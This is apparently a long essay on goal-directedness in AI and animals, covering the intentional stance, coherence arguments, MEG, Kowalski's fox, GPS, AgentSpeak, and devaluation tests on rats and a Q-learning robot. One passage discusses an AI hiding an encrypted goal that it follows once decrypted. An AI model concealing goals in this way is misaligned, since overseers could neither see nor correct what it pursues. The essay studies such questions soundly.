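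McCarthy thought that attributing goals would be useful even to someone who knew the physics of their world exactly. He imagined a world based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. Robots built out of these cells know the rule and the starting position, but they can simulate their world only more slowly than it runs, so they can never use a simulation to predict a rival's next move in time. McCarthy claimed, without proof, that a successful robot would have to assume that the others act in ways they believe will achieve their goals.

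### Any behaviour maximises something

An obvious worry is that the intentional stance attributes goals to everything. A rock, for example, behaves exactly as it would if it wanted to stay where it is. We can state the worry precisely using utility functions. For anything a system has done, we can define a utility function that gives 1 to that exact history and 0 to every other, so the system has maximised its utility whatever it did. The version of the house program that loops forever maximises a function that gives 1 to never printing anything.

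AI researchers know this point mainly from a dispute about coherence arguments, which are meant to show that anyone who breaks certain rules of choice will end up worse off by their own standards. If I would pay a penny to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for juice, and another to swap juice for tea, someone can take three pennies from me and leave me with the tea I started with. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences obey a short list of such rules chooses as if it were maximising the average value of some utility function. The dispute is over whether it follows that very capable AI systems will avoid such losses and must therefore pursue goals.

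In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), Shah denied that this follows. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his argument in two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. So maximising some utility function does not show that a system has goals. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates the first premise with a creature that just twitches. Even my penny-losing trades become rational if I value going round in that circle. The logic is hard to fault, and the comment calls it technically sound, but says Shah missed an important connection between coherence and goals. A blog post, *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), also sides with Shah, but finds the issue more complicated than he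 made it out to be.

Shah was criticising an argument about AI, but his first premise would also refute the view in this section if having a goal only meant that some utility function fits the system's behaviour. Dennett requires that the goal help us predict the behaviour. The function that fits the rock doesn't do this, because we can write it down only after we have seen what the rock did.

### What a goal has to earn

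The usual reply to the triviality objection is therefore that we should attribute a goal to a system only if doing so shortens our description of its behaviour by more than the length of the words needed to state the goal. Those words should also do better than a mechanical description of similar length. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written at length about AI and optimisation, compares this to sending a message in as few symbols as possible. Saying what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the rest of the message. If a coin always comes up heads, "the coin wants to come up heads" is no shorter than "the coin always comes up heads". By contrast, someone who watches Garry Kasparov play a weak opponent usually can't predict his next move but can predict that he will win.

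Shah gives a similar test in his post *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*. He compares two programs that play perfect noughts and crosses. One reads the rules and searches for the best move, and the other looks up its move in a giant table. They play identically until someone changes the rules so that three in a row loses. The first program still plays perfectly, but the second now loses to almost anyone. If we assume that each program wants to win, we can predict what the first will do under the new rules, but we will be wrong about the second.

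We can make the same comparison in Prolog. This one-line program gives the right answer to the query about the study:

```
path(hall,study,[hall,kitchen,study]).
```

It gives that answer whatever doors we add or remove and can't answer any other query, whereas the house program's answers change with its facts.

### Counting bits in the house

We can measure how much a goal helps us predict the house program's output. If we delete `door(garden,study)`, the hall still has doors to the kitchen and the garden, but only the kitchen leads to the study, so the program prints `[hall,kitchen,study]`. Suppose each step of this route is a choice among the available doors. The hall has two, so a coin flip gives the kitchen a probability of 1/2. The hypothesis that the program seeks the room in the query gives the kitchen a probability of 1. The gain is log₂(1 ÷ 1/2), or one bit. The kitchen has only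 one door, so the gain there is zero.

But "it takes the first door listed" also predicts the kitchen and gains one bit. To separate the two hypotheses, we have to change the query or the facts. A wrong prediction made with certainty scores minus infinity, so from here on we give each hypothesis a 10% chance of error. A correct prediction then scores 0.85 bits and a wrong one scores −2.32. When both doors lead to the room in the query, the goal hypothesis favours neither door and scores 0.

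| Doors from the hall, in order | Does the garden lead to the study? | Room in the query | Next room on the printed route | "Seeks the room in the query" | "Takes the first door listed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kitchen, garden | No | study | kitchen | +0.85 | +0.85 |
| kitchen, garden | No | garden | garden | +0.85 | −2.32 |
| garden, kitchen | No | study | kitchen | +0.85 | −2.32 |
| kitchen, garden | Yes | study | kitchen | 0 | +0.85 |
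| garden, kitchen | Yes | study | garden | 0 | +0.85 |
| Total | | | | +2.54 | −2.10 |

The goal hypothesis scores higher, but it doesn't predict which door the system will take when both lead to the room in the query. A mixture of the two hypotheses scores higher than either. It predicts that the system takes the first listed door from which it can reach that room. This mixed hypothesis scores 4.24 bits over the five cases, and half of it describes the mechanism.

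The result also depends on what we predict. In the third case, the system tries the garden first, finds no way on, and backtracks to the kitchen, but the printed route leaves this out. If we predict which door the system tries first, "it takes the first door listed" is right every time and scores 4.24 bits, while "it seeks the room in the query" is wrong in the second and third cases and scores −3.80. So the goal helps us predict the program's answers but not its search. It doesn't help with the endless loop either, because someone who relied on it would keep waiting for a route unless she also knew about the order of the clauses.

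The comparison also leaves out a rival description from the design stance, "it prints routes to the room in the query". This yields the same predictions as "it seeks the room in the query" without suggesting that the program wants anything. For a program this small, I can't find a prediction that requires the intentional stance.

 

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison between goals and mechanisms into a calculation. They call a system a device if we describe it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent if we describe it by what it is trying to achieve. Their method starts with even odds on the two. It then works out how probable the observed behaviour would be if the system were a device, averaging over many possible rules, and how probable it would be if the system were an agent, averaging over many possible goals. Bayes' rule turns the two figures into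 a probability that the system is an agent:

```
P(agent | behaviour)  =        P(behaviour | agent)
                         ---------------------------------------------
                         P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)
```

They tried this on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device description, the triangle chooses each move from its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, while in the agent description, it tries to reach one of the balloons, with some probability of a mistake at each step. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description made its path nearly a thousand times more probable than the device description did. When it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, where 36 would have been enough, it was still clearly classified as an agent, because few simple rules would have taken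 it there at all. When it ran in circles or turned at every wall, it was classified as a device. When it moved randomly, the probability that it was a device was 92%, though neither description predicted its movement well.

These verdicts depend on the goals and rules included in the method. The only goals available in the experiment were the four balloons, so the method could not describe the triangle turning at walls as wanting to avoid them. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. It counted as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues had allowed for agents that switch goals; with a fixed goal, the device description fitted better. They accept that the verdicts depend on the observer and call the resulting probability subjective.

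A more general version of their method would consider every rule that a computer could follow and give shorter rules more weight. The difficulty is that one of these rules is an interpreter that takes in a goal and works out what to do, so any agent can be redescribed as a device by adding the fixed length of the interpreter to its description. The house program together with a Prolog system is a device of this kind. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising rules that take a long time to compute, which would give the redescription less weight.

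### Changing the environment, and a formula

"Discovering Agents" (Zachary Kenton and colleagues, 2022) instead defines an agent as a system that adapts when the workings of its environment change. A mouse that normally turns towards cheese would be an agent if it turned the other way when that led to the cheese instead. The house program does well on this test if its environment is its list of facts, but not if its environment is the actual house, since locking a real door doesn't change its answer.

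MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, build on this work but criticise it on two main points. The answer depends on which variables the modeller has labelled as "mechanisms", so two descriptions of what is essentially the same situation can disagree about whether it contains an agent. The answer is also a plain yes or no. Their own measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, comes in degrees. For a utility function U and a system that behaves according to a policy π, it is

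```
MEG_U(π)  =  max over π' in Π_U of  E_π [ Σ_D ( log π'(D | Pa_D) − log 1/|dom(D)| ) ]
```

A policy gives the probability of each option in each situation. D stands for a decision, Pa_D for the information the system has when it makes that decision, and |dom(D)| for the number of options. The first logarithm measures how well a model policy π' predicts the decision, and the second measures how well random guessing would predict it. E_π averages the difference over what the system actually does, and the formula adds up these averages for all its decisions.

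The model policies in Π_U cover every possible degree of success at pursuing U. For each average utility the system could achieve, the set contains the most random policy that achieves it, so the only assumption about the system is how well it does. A clumsy system can therefore count as pursuing something. Suppose cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability, and a mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model policy does the same, and its predictions have an average log probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin flip. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69. These figures use natural logarithms, so 0.69 is the same as one bit, the house program's score at the hall.

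The house program's MEG depends on whether the utility function U can take account of the query. Suppose that users ask for the study half the time and the garden half the time, with the door between the two still missing. If U depends only on where the route ends, MEG is zero, because the program goes to each room equally often and looks random. If U is 1 for a route that ends in the room named in the query, MEG is one bit. MacDermott and colleagues argue more generally that we have to include the instruction when we measure a system that takes instructions.

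The measure is also zero for anything the system's decisions can't affect. If nobody reads the printed route, the program scores zero for getting people to the study. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because the formula measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give the first mouse a negative score instead.

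They tested MEG on a small grid where an agent has to reach a target without being blown off a cliff. An agent following the best policy scored 37.8 when the target was one square, and 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 when it was two, three and four squares. Reaching a larger target is generally weaker evidence of a goal, since more policies would reach it, although the score rose slightly between three squares and four. When the method instead searched for the utility function that fitted best, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares and so looked like an agent that wanted those squares in particular.

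The triviality objection returns if we choose the wrong variables. Any system that behaves deterministically gets the highest possible score for pursuing its own actions if the range of utility functions is wide enough. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals with respect to things other than the actions, and they warn that measuring a language model with respect to the text it writes would tell us little. The warning also applies to the house program, since its only output is a printed route. Its score of one bit is informative only because we chose the utility function before looking at the answers.

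MEG also measures behaviour only in the situations that come up. If users asked only for the study and nobody edited the facts, the house program and the one-line program with the stored answer would get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that deliberately changing the situation, as Kenton's definition requires, might separate real goals from ones that happen to fit, but they leave this to future work.

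Researchers have continued to work on such measures, including some for language models. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) cites both MEG and *Agents and Devices*, and its title describes what many people dislike about the approach. If goals depend on who is looking, it seems that a system could lose its goals when somebody learns how it works. Shah makes a related distinction in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*. "It is pursuing a goal" can mean that we know too little about a system to have a better model of it, which doesn't tell us much about the system. The、statement is more informative if it means that modelling the system as goal-directed accurately predicts its behaviour in new situations.

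### Two systems that paint things blue

In 2013, two people argued about whether there is a fact about which goals a system has, in the comments on Rob Bensinger's LessWrong post "The genie knows, but doesn't care". A critic thought it extraordinarily difficult to get a machine to pursue any definite goal. Bensinger replied that goals are much simpler than that, because they are just the outcomes a system tends to produce. A commenter called TheOtherDave objected that volcanoes and protons would then have goals.

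Bensinger accepted that one could describe earthquakes and particles as having goals, but said this wasn't useful, because equally simple explanations tell us more about the mechanism. He proposed to talk about what a system wants only when its workings are too complicated to follow but its results are still predictable. McCarthy would have disagreed with this criterion. He thought complexity was mostly irrelevant, since a car is more complex than a thermostat, yet it is hard to say what a car believes or wants.

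TheOtherDave then described two systems, S1 and S2, that both paint everything blue. Someone installs a button that alters human brains so that everything looks blue. S1 presses the button and stops painting, while S2 ignores it and carries on. Over a wide range of other changes, S1 keeps choosing whatever makes the most things look blue to humans, and S2 keeps painting. TheOtherDave was willing to take the intentional stance towards S1 but didn't know whether S2 had a goal.

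Bensinger could accept the contrast. He thought that S1 had a single final goal throughout and that only its means had changed. They disagreed about what such tests reveal. For TheOtherDave, a goal is a state inside the system that causes its behaviour. The behaviour is evidence of the goal, but we can be wrong about what the goal is. For Bensinger, a goal is more like a centre of gravity, which helps us predict how an object will move even though it isn't a part of the object. He cited the blue-minimizing robot, where it may be impossible to say which part contains the preference.

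Bensinger and TheOtherDave discussed an AI that builds a shell around the Sun to collect its energy. It could have the goal of surrounding the Sun, or the goal of surrounding the Sun if there is one. Bensinger thought that if the Sun is always there, we can describe the AI either way. TheOtherDave replied that we could find out which description is right by putting the AI somewhere without a Sun and watching whether it tried to make one. He thought one of them would be right even if nobody ever ran the test.

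Bensinger later put his view in terms of dispositions, or what a system would do across many possible situations, not just what it has done. This brings the two views much closer, since a disposition to build a Sun is also a fact about the AI that we might never observe. It also rules out the utility functions that Shah complained about, which fit only a single history. We can easily find the house program's dispositions by editing the facts, changing the query and seeing what it does.

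Another commenter described a case where dispositions may not be enough: an AI that stores its goal in encrypted form and will follow it once it has decrypted it. Decryption might take so long that the goal never affects anything the AI does except the decryption itself. The commenter thought we could still learn the goal from the AI's design. Bensinger didn't think a well-enough encrypted preference should count as a preference, since by that standard almost any lump of matter could be one, given a machine with the right key.

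## The view that a goal is a working part of the system

TheOtherDave thought that a goal is a state inside a system that causes its behaviour. This definition is too broad, because a flat battery is also a state inside a robot that affects what it does, and nobody would call it a goal. On a common definition in AI, a system has a goal if it represents an end, models what its actions would bring about, and uses that model to select its actions.

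A woman on her way to the study meets all three conditions. She has the study in mind, expects the kitchen to lead there, and goes into the kitchen because of that expectation. If she went into the kitchen purely out of habit, reaching the study would not be her goal on this view, even if she always ended up there.

### Three conditions and a locked door

The house program meets the first condition fairly well, because the query `path(hall,study,P)` describes a result that the system doesn't have yet. But that result is a list of rooms that forms a path, and the query doesn't describe anyone being in the study.

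Whether the program meets the second condition depends on how we read its facts. We can treat `door(hall,kitchen)` as a small model of an action, in which whoever goes through this door from the hall will be in the kitchen. The rule for `path` then predicts where a series of such moves would end. But these are a walker's moves. The Prolog system matches clauses, assigns values and prints, and no clause in the program describes the effects of those operations.

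Whether the system meets the third condition depends on what we count as an action. Its model of the house determines what it prints, since it prints a route only if the facts make it a path. But it searches in the order of the clauses, taking the first one that matches without working out where it would lead.

A more serious problem is that nothing ties the facts to the house. We can see this by changing the two separately:

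| Real door from kitchen to study | The fact `door(kitchen,study)` | First answer |
|---|---|---|
| Open | In the program | `[hall,kitchen,study]` |
| Locked | In the program | `[hall,kitchen,study]` |
| Open | Deleted | `[hall,garden,study]` |
| Locked | Deleted | `[hall,garden,study]` |

The state of the real door makes no difference to the answer.

People can seem to fail this test too. Someone in the hall who doesn't know that the far door is locked will also set out through the kitchen. But she will discover her mistake when she tries the handle, and then go round by the garden. The house program cannot try the handle. A programmer could add a sensor that deletes the fact whenever someone locks the door, so that the answers follow the state of the door, but the system would still only print the route.

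### Kowalski's fox

An early version of Kowalski's chapter *A Logical Framework for Combining Goal-reduction, Condition-action Rules and More* describes the same problem in traditional logic, which it calls "closed to changes in the world". Kowalski's solution limits logic programs to representing an agent's beliefs. The agent's goals form a separate component, and the agent uses both in a cycle of observing, thinking, deciding and acting.

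Kowalski (2010) explains in *Computational Logic and Human Thinking* that the world determines whether beliefs are true, whereas an agent acts to make its goals true. The same sentence, such as "The fox has the cheese", can be a belief if the fox uses it as information or a goal if she tries to make it true. Its role in the system determines which it is, so we can't tell from the wording alone.

His main example is Aesop's fable in which a fox flatters a crow into singing, so that it drops its cheese. In Prolog notation, the fox's goal and beliefs are roughly as follows, though the first line is not a Prolog clause:

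```
Goal:      if hungry(fox) then has(fox,F) and food(F) and eats(fox,F)

Beliefs:   has(A,O) :- near(A,O), picks_up(A,O).
           near(fox,cheese) :- has(crow,cheese), sings(crow).
           sings(crow) :- praises(fox,crow).
           food(cheese).
```

A philosophy lecture also called *The Fox and the Crow* explains why the query `has(fox,cheese)` fails if we give it to Prolog without the cycle. Even after we add the fact that the crow has the cheese, backward chaining gets as far as `praises(fox,crow)` and `picks_up(fox,cheese)` and then fails, because the fox has done neither. This is logically correct, since her beliefs don't imply that she has the cheese, and she has to change the world before they will. A programmer could make the query succeed by adding both actions as facts, but the system would then report that the fox had the cheese when she hadn't moved.

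Kowalski's agent instead treats these two statements as actions to perform. He follows the fox through nine cycles, allowing her at most one step of reasoning in each:

| Cycle | What the fox observes | What she works out | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She is hungry. | She needs to have some food and eat it. | |
| 2 | | To have food, she must be near it and pick it up. | |
| 3 | The crow has cheese. | She will be near the cheese if the crow sings. | |
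| 4 | | The cheese can be the food, so she needs the crow to sing. | |
| 5 | | The crow will sing if she praises it. | Praises the crow |
| 6 | She has praised the crow. | Picking up the cheese and eating it remain. | Tries to pick up the cheese |
| 7 | She has failed to pick it up. | | Tries again |
| 8 | She has picked it up. | Only eating it remains. | Eats the cheese |
| 9 | She has eaten it. | | |

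The fox meets all three conditions. She represents having food, her beliefs predict what praising the crow will lead to, and she praises the crow because of that prediction. She also takes in new facts. In the third cycle she could have kept reasoning about food in general, but Kowalski gives priority to new observations in case they reveal an emergency or an opportunity.

In the seventh cycle, the fox fails to pick up the cheese, perhaps because it hasn't reached the ground yet. Kowalski suggests thinking of an attempted action as a query to the world. The fox in effect asks "Do I pick up the cheese?" and the answer is no. If a robot tries to move forward and the distance is a variable, the answer supplies its value. The house program answers a user's query from its own facts, whereas the answer to the agent's query comes from the world.

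The cycle checks whether each action succeeds, but not whether the actions achieve their goal. Kowalski acknowledges this gap in a footnote to the early version of the chapter. If the cheese were made of wax, the fox could carry out her whole plan and still be hungry. In the 2010 version, Kowalski says that the agent should monitor its goals as well. If every action succeeds and the goal is still unmet, at least one of the beliefs connecting the actions to the goal must be false, and the agent can look for it and correct it.

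Kakas, Mancarella, Sadri and colleagues (2008) build on this kind of design in *Computational Logic Foundations of KGP Agents*. In their KGP (Knowledge, Goals and Plan) model, an agent adjusts its goals and plans as its surroundings change. A separate set of rules determines what the agent should do next in the circumstances, so the order of its steps can also change.

### Achievement goals, maintenance goals and constraints

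The fox's goal of having food and eating it is an achievement goal, which describes a state that an agent tries to bring about. It comes from a maintenance goal, the standing rule that when she becomes hungry, she gets food and eats it. Eating the cheese completes the achievement goal, but the maintenance goal remains for the next time she is hungry. A Prolog query resembles an achievement goal in form. The house program doesn't have anything like a maintenance goal, because nothing in it starts a new search when circumstances change.

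Kowalski treats a maintenance goal as an ordinary "if … then" statement that the agent has to keep true. Such a statement is false only when its condition holds and its conclusion doesn't. An agent can therefore keep "if there is an emergency, I get help" true either by getting help when there is an emergency or by preventing emergencies. A simple rule that calls for help in an emergency can do only the first.

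Kowalski writes a prohibition, which is a kind of constraint, as a maintenance goal whose conclusion is "false", so "do not steal" becomes "if you steal, then false". The only way to keep this statement true is never to steal. We could forbid a house robot to use the garden in the rain in the same way. If the robot considered going into the garden while it was raining, one step of reasoning would give "false", and it would have to reject the plan. Constraints can also apply to beliefs, as in Kowalski's example of a family database that rejects any new entry that would make someone their own ancestor.

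Kowalski sometimes uses "goal" more broadly than the view in this section allows. In one of his examples, an agent sees that the grass is wet, treats "the grass is wet" as a goal, and reasons backwards to two possible causes, rain and a sprinkler. Nobody in the example is trying to make the grass wet. Kowalski acknowledges in a footnote that this extends the notion of a goal, and explains that finding a plan and finding an explanation both involve looking for assumptions from which a conclusion follows. Backward reasoning is therefore compatible with having a goal in the ordinary sense, but it is no evidence of one, because a detective reasons the same way about a murder she didn't want to happen.

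### Differences and operators in the General Problem Solver

Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, or GPS, stored its goals as structures in memory. Newell (1963) says in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* that they describe "the situations GPS wishes to obtain". McDermott would have objected to the word "wishes", but GPS did use these structures to record what it had already tried. Each took about 100 to 150 words of memory, compared with about 30 for a logical expression. The guide also lists a test for whether two goals are identical. The looping version of the house program could have used a similar test to detect that it had returned to its original query.

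GPS worked by means-ends analysis, which compares the present situation with the desired one, finds a difference, and looks for an operation that would reduce it. Its three types of goal were to transform one thing into another, to reduce a difference, and to apply an operation. Pursuing one goal could create another. For example, if an operation didn't fit the present situation, GPS could set a goal of changing the situation until the operation fit.

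One problem in the guide is to transform "R and (if not P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". R is on the left in the first expression and on the right in the second, which suggests swapping the two halves. That leaves "if not P then Q" where "Q or P" should be. A rule for replacing "if … then" with "or" produces "P or Q", and swapping P and Q gives the desired expression. At each step, the difference from the desired expression determines which operation to try.

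GPS does better than Prolog on the third condition because it selects an operation for its likely effect, using a table that lists which operations can reduce which differences. The house program never compares its current room with the study to decide which door to try next.

It is less clear how GPS would do on the locked-door test. When it works on a logical formula, there is no separate world that its facts could fail to match, because the formula it changes is the one in memory. GPS also solved the puzzle of missionaries and cannibals crossing a river in a small boat. If there were a real river and the boat sank, GPS would continue to move the missionaries back and forth in memory.

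### AgentSpeak and goals that outlast a plan

Belief-desire-intention systems are agent programs with separate stores for what the agent believes, what it wants and what it has committed to doing. Rao (1996), who introduced AgentSpeak for writing such agents, observed that working systems had tended to treat beliefs, desires and intentions as data structures. The goals of such a system are therefore parts of it in a fairly literal sense.

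Suppose we want a robot in the hall to reach the study. The following AgentSpeak program adapts some patterns from Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge, in *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns*:

```
+!at(study) : at(study)          <- true.
+!at(study) : not tried(kitchen) <- +tried(kitchen); go(kitchen); go(study); ?at(study).
+!at(study) : not tried(garden)  <- +tried(garden); go(garden); go(study); ?at(study).
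-!at(study) : true               <- go(hall); !at(study).
```

Each line is a plan. The part before the colon is the event that triggers it, the part between the colon and the arrow is a condition, and the steps come after the arrow. The expression `!at(study)` is the goal of being in the study. In the first plan, the robot does nothing if it is already there. The second sends it through the kitchen and the third through the garden, unless it has already tried that route. At the end of both, `?at(study)` checks whether the robot believes it is in the study. Without this check, the plan would count as a success once the robot had carried out its steps, wherever it was.

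If someone has locked the door between the kitchen and the study, the robot enters the kitchen but fails to get any further. The failure triggers the last line, which sends the robot back to the hall and gives it the same goal again. It has now tried the kitchen, so it takes the garden route.

This is like Prolog's backtracking, except that Prolog only has to undo some values in memory to return to an earlier choice, while the robot has to leave the kitchen. Hübner and colleagues point out that reversing the effects of actions may take further actions, which is why the last plan includes `go(hall)`. If the real doors worked in only one direction, like those in the house program, a robot in the kitchen would be stuck, although Prolog would still find the garden route.

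The goal outlasts the failed plan only because the programmer wrote the last line. Without that line, the robot would normally drop the goal, although programmers can change this in Jason, the AgentSpeak interpreter that Hübner and colleagues use. They report that Rao's original language had the notation `-!` but that he never defined it, and they chose to use it for handling failures.

Programmers can also decide when the robot should give up. Under what Hübner and colleagues call blind commitment, the robot drops a goal only once it has achieved it. Under single-minded commitment, it also drops a goal that it comes to believe is impossible, perhaps because its battery is too low. Under open-minded commitment, it drops a goal in either of these cases and also when it no longer has any reason to pursue it. For example, a robot on its way to fetch a beer should turn round if its owner no longer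 wants one.

The study robot persists and responds to what happens in the house, but it is weak on the second condition because it has no belief that going through the kitchen leads to the study. The programmer knew this and wrote it into a plan. If someone knocked through a new door from the hall to the study, the robot couldn't use it even if it saw the door, because none of its plans includes it. The house program has a model it can reuse, so if we added `door(hall,study)`, its answers would include the new route. But the program has no contact with the house. Kowalski's fox has both a model it can reuse and contact with its surroundings.

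### Reflex agents

A simple reflex agent responds to what it perceives now and has no model of what its actions will lead to. The philosophy lecture asks whether a vacuum cleaner that works in two places, A and B, has a goal. The vacuum cleaner checks where it is and whether the floor is dirty, sucks if it is, moves to the other place and starts again. On the view in this section it has no goal, because no part of it represents a clean floor. Once both places are clean, it keeps moving between them. If someone reversed the motor so that it blew dust out, the vacuum cleaner would still run the motor wherever it found dirt.

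The crow in the fable is a reflex agent too, since it responds to praise by singing. *The Fox and the Crow* describes a cleverer crow that also wants to sing but, unlike the first, compares singing with keeping the cheese. It uses the fox's beliefs to work out that if it sang, the fox would be near the cheese and would probably pick it up, so it keeps its beak shut.

Kowalski describes a wood louse with three rules: move forward if the way is clear, turn right if there is an obstacle, and stop when tired. He lists these as goals because he regards a rule for responding to a situation as a maintenance goal whose conclusion is an immediate action. They are not goals by the three conditions, since they specify what the louse should do but not an end it should reach.

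### Goals that nobody stored, and stored goals that do nothing

The main objection to this view is that storing a goal is neither necessary nor sufficient for having one. Kowalski uses the example of a louse to show that it isn't necessary. He imagines a designer who wants the louse to stay alive as long as possible and to have as many children as possible. Because the louse can't reason, she works backwards from these aims to nine rules for it, such as running away from an attack and eating when it is hungry and there is food ahead. The finished louse flees, eats and mates in ways that serve both aims, but neither aim is stored in it. Evolution could produce a similar creature without a designer.

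The conclusion that a louse has no goals may be easy to accept, but the same argument applies to people. Kowalski describes a passenger on the London Underground who sees smoke, concludes that there is an emergency, and works out that she can get help by pressing the alarm button. With practice, she could replace this reasoning with the rule "if there is smoke, press the button". It would be strange if she no longer had the goal of getting help because she had learned to get it faster.

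Kowalski's account of what happens when the button is broken suggests a reply. A passenger who had only the rule might not realise that anything was wrong, while one who still had the goal could look for another way to alert the driver. Unlike the louse, people can usually step back from a habit and think about what it was for, so the practised passenger keeps her goal even when she isn't using it.

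The louse would need a huge number of rules to deal with every possible breakdown. Each of the four doors in the house can be open or locked, so a robot could store a route to the study for each of the 16 combinations. With 30 doors there would be more than a billion combinations, but the house program would still need only one fact per door. So a system that copes with many kinds of change probably has some compact model of its surroundings, even if nobody wrote one.

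This is only probable, because some simple processes adapt without a model. Water poured into the hall would reach the lowest room through whichever doors were open. But it would never flow up a step to reach a lower room on the other side, whereas a person will walk away from the study if that is the only way to reach it. Behaviour like the person's is better evidence for a model. The model need not consist of sentences like Kowalski's. Something in an evolved or trained system might do the same job in a form that nobody can read, though it would be harder to find.

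The other half of the objection is that a system can store a goal that has no effect. If we add the fact `goal(study)` to the house program, the program runs as before, because no rule mentions `goal`. The encrypted goal in the previous section is similar, at least until the AI decrypts it. The third condition excludes these cases, since a stored sentence is not a goal unless the system uses it to select actions.

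A harder case is a stored goal that affects what a system does without representing what its name suggests or describing any state the system could bring about. Hübner and colleagues describe a museum robot with a goal called `patrol`, which makes it wander around at night. The robot can never achieve this goal, because nothing it perceives or does will ever add the belief `patrol` to its store. They designed it this way so that the robot would keep wandering until dawn.

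The same robot has a goal called `battery_charged`, which works differently. When its battery falls below 20%, the robot deletes the belief `battery_charged` and looks for a power supply. It restores the belief only when the battery is full. We could rename this goal `g0035` and it would still concern the battery, because the battery reading determines when the robot starts and stops pursuing it. This connection lets us identify the state the robot is trying to bring about without relying on the programmer's choice of words, although Searle would deny that a sensor gives the symbol any meaning of its own. The word `study` in the house program has no similar connection to a room.

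## How goals in learning agents differ from goals written in logic

Anyone who can read the query `path(hall,study,P)` knows what the house program has to prove, and a user who wants a route to the garden only has to change one word. A learning agent contains no such line. The robot in the first section, which found the study by trial and error, might have learned to go to the study, to go to the brightest room, or just to go straight ahead through two doors. If the study is the brightest room and lies two doors straight ahead, all three earn the same reward. The robot's designers know what they rewarded, but to find out what it learned to pursue, they have to change something and watch what it does.

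Psychologists have the same difficulty with rats, and since the 1980s they have had a test for it.

### Spoiling the food

A rat may press a lever for food because it wants the food and knows that pressing produces it. It may also press out of habit, because past rewards have made the sight of the lever trigger the movement. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) calls the action goal-directed if the animal knows what the action leads to and wants that outcome when it acts. *GOALIATH*, a paper on the psychology of goals, credits similar criteria to Heyes and Dickinson, who called them the belief and desire criteria.

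The test is to make the food less attractive while the rat is away from the lever. *Investigating habits* describes an early experiment by Adams in which rats learned to press a lever for food. Adams then paired the food with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, so that the rats came to dislike the food. When he gave them the lever again, pressing it no longer produced anything. Rats that had not trained for long pressed less. Pressing the lever had never brought them food they disliked, so they must have combined what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the food. Dolan and Dayan explain that after much longer training, animals tend to keep responding for an outcome they no longer want.

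The last stage has to take place without food, because if every press produced a sickening pellet, even a rat acting purely from habit would eventually learn to stop. Psychologists want to know whether the behaviour changes at once, before the animal can learn anything new about pressing. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026) reports a gentler version with two flavours of a nutritional drink. Mice with limited training pressed less after 45 minutes of drinking the flavour they had worked for than after 45 minutes of drinking the other. They drank about the same amount each time, so fullness alone can't explain the difference.

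In a companion test of the belief criterion, the experimenter makes food equally available whether or not the rat presses. A goal-directed rat then presses less, because pressing no longer makes food more likely.

Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, point out that a change in behaviour after devaluation can confirm goal-directed control, but that psychologists have no comparable way of confirming a habit. A rat that keeps pressing may have a habit, or the experimenter may have failed to put it off the food. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that weak devaluation can make goal-directed actions look like habits. Results with people are less consistent than those with rats. Dolan and Dayan describe an experiment by Tricomi and colleagues in which people became insensitive to the change in value after extensive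 training, as rats do. But *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to produce habits in people through long training, two of them with Tricomi's task.

### A robot that learned the way to the study

Experimenters can also run the test in a maze. The rat may have learned where the food is, or only which way to turn. *Place vs. Response Learning* describes how experimenters make the food unpleasant and then see whether the rat still runs to it. The house is a small maze, so we can try this on a robot that has learned its way around by Q-learning, one of the simplest methods of learning from reward.

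The robot keeps a number for each move it can make from each room, which estimates how much reward will follow. After every move it adjusts the number:

```
new value = old value + 0.5 × (reward + 0.9 × best value in next room − old value)
```

The 0.5 is the learning rate, so each update moves the robot's estimate halfway from its old value to the new evidence. The 0.9 is the discount, which makes a reward worth a tenth less for each extra step it takes to reach. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for entering the study, where each trip ends, and has always gone through the kitchen. After many trips, the move from the kitchen to the study has a value of 1, and the move from the hall to the kitchen has a value of 0.9.

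Now we devalue the study by carrying the robot there and giving it no reward, just as Adams let his rats discover, without touching the lever, that the food was nasty. Neither number changes, because each belongs to a move and the robot hasn't made either move. When we put it back in the hall, it sets off for the kitchen as usual.

If we let it continue, it does learn, but slowly:

| Trips since the reward stopped | Value of hall to kitchen | Value of kitchen to study |
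|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.675 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.450 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.281 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 0.169 | 0.031 |

On the first trip, the robot updates the value of the hall move as it enters the kitchen. The next move still has a value of 1, so the hall move's value stays at 0.9. The robot then reaches the study, finds no reward, and halves the value of the second move. This lowers the hall move's value on the second trip. After n trips, the values of the two moves are 0.9 × (n + 1)/2ⁿ and 1/2ⁿ.

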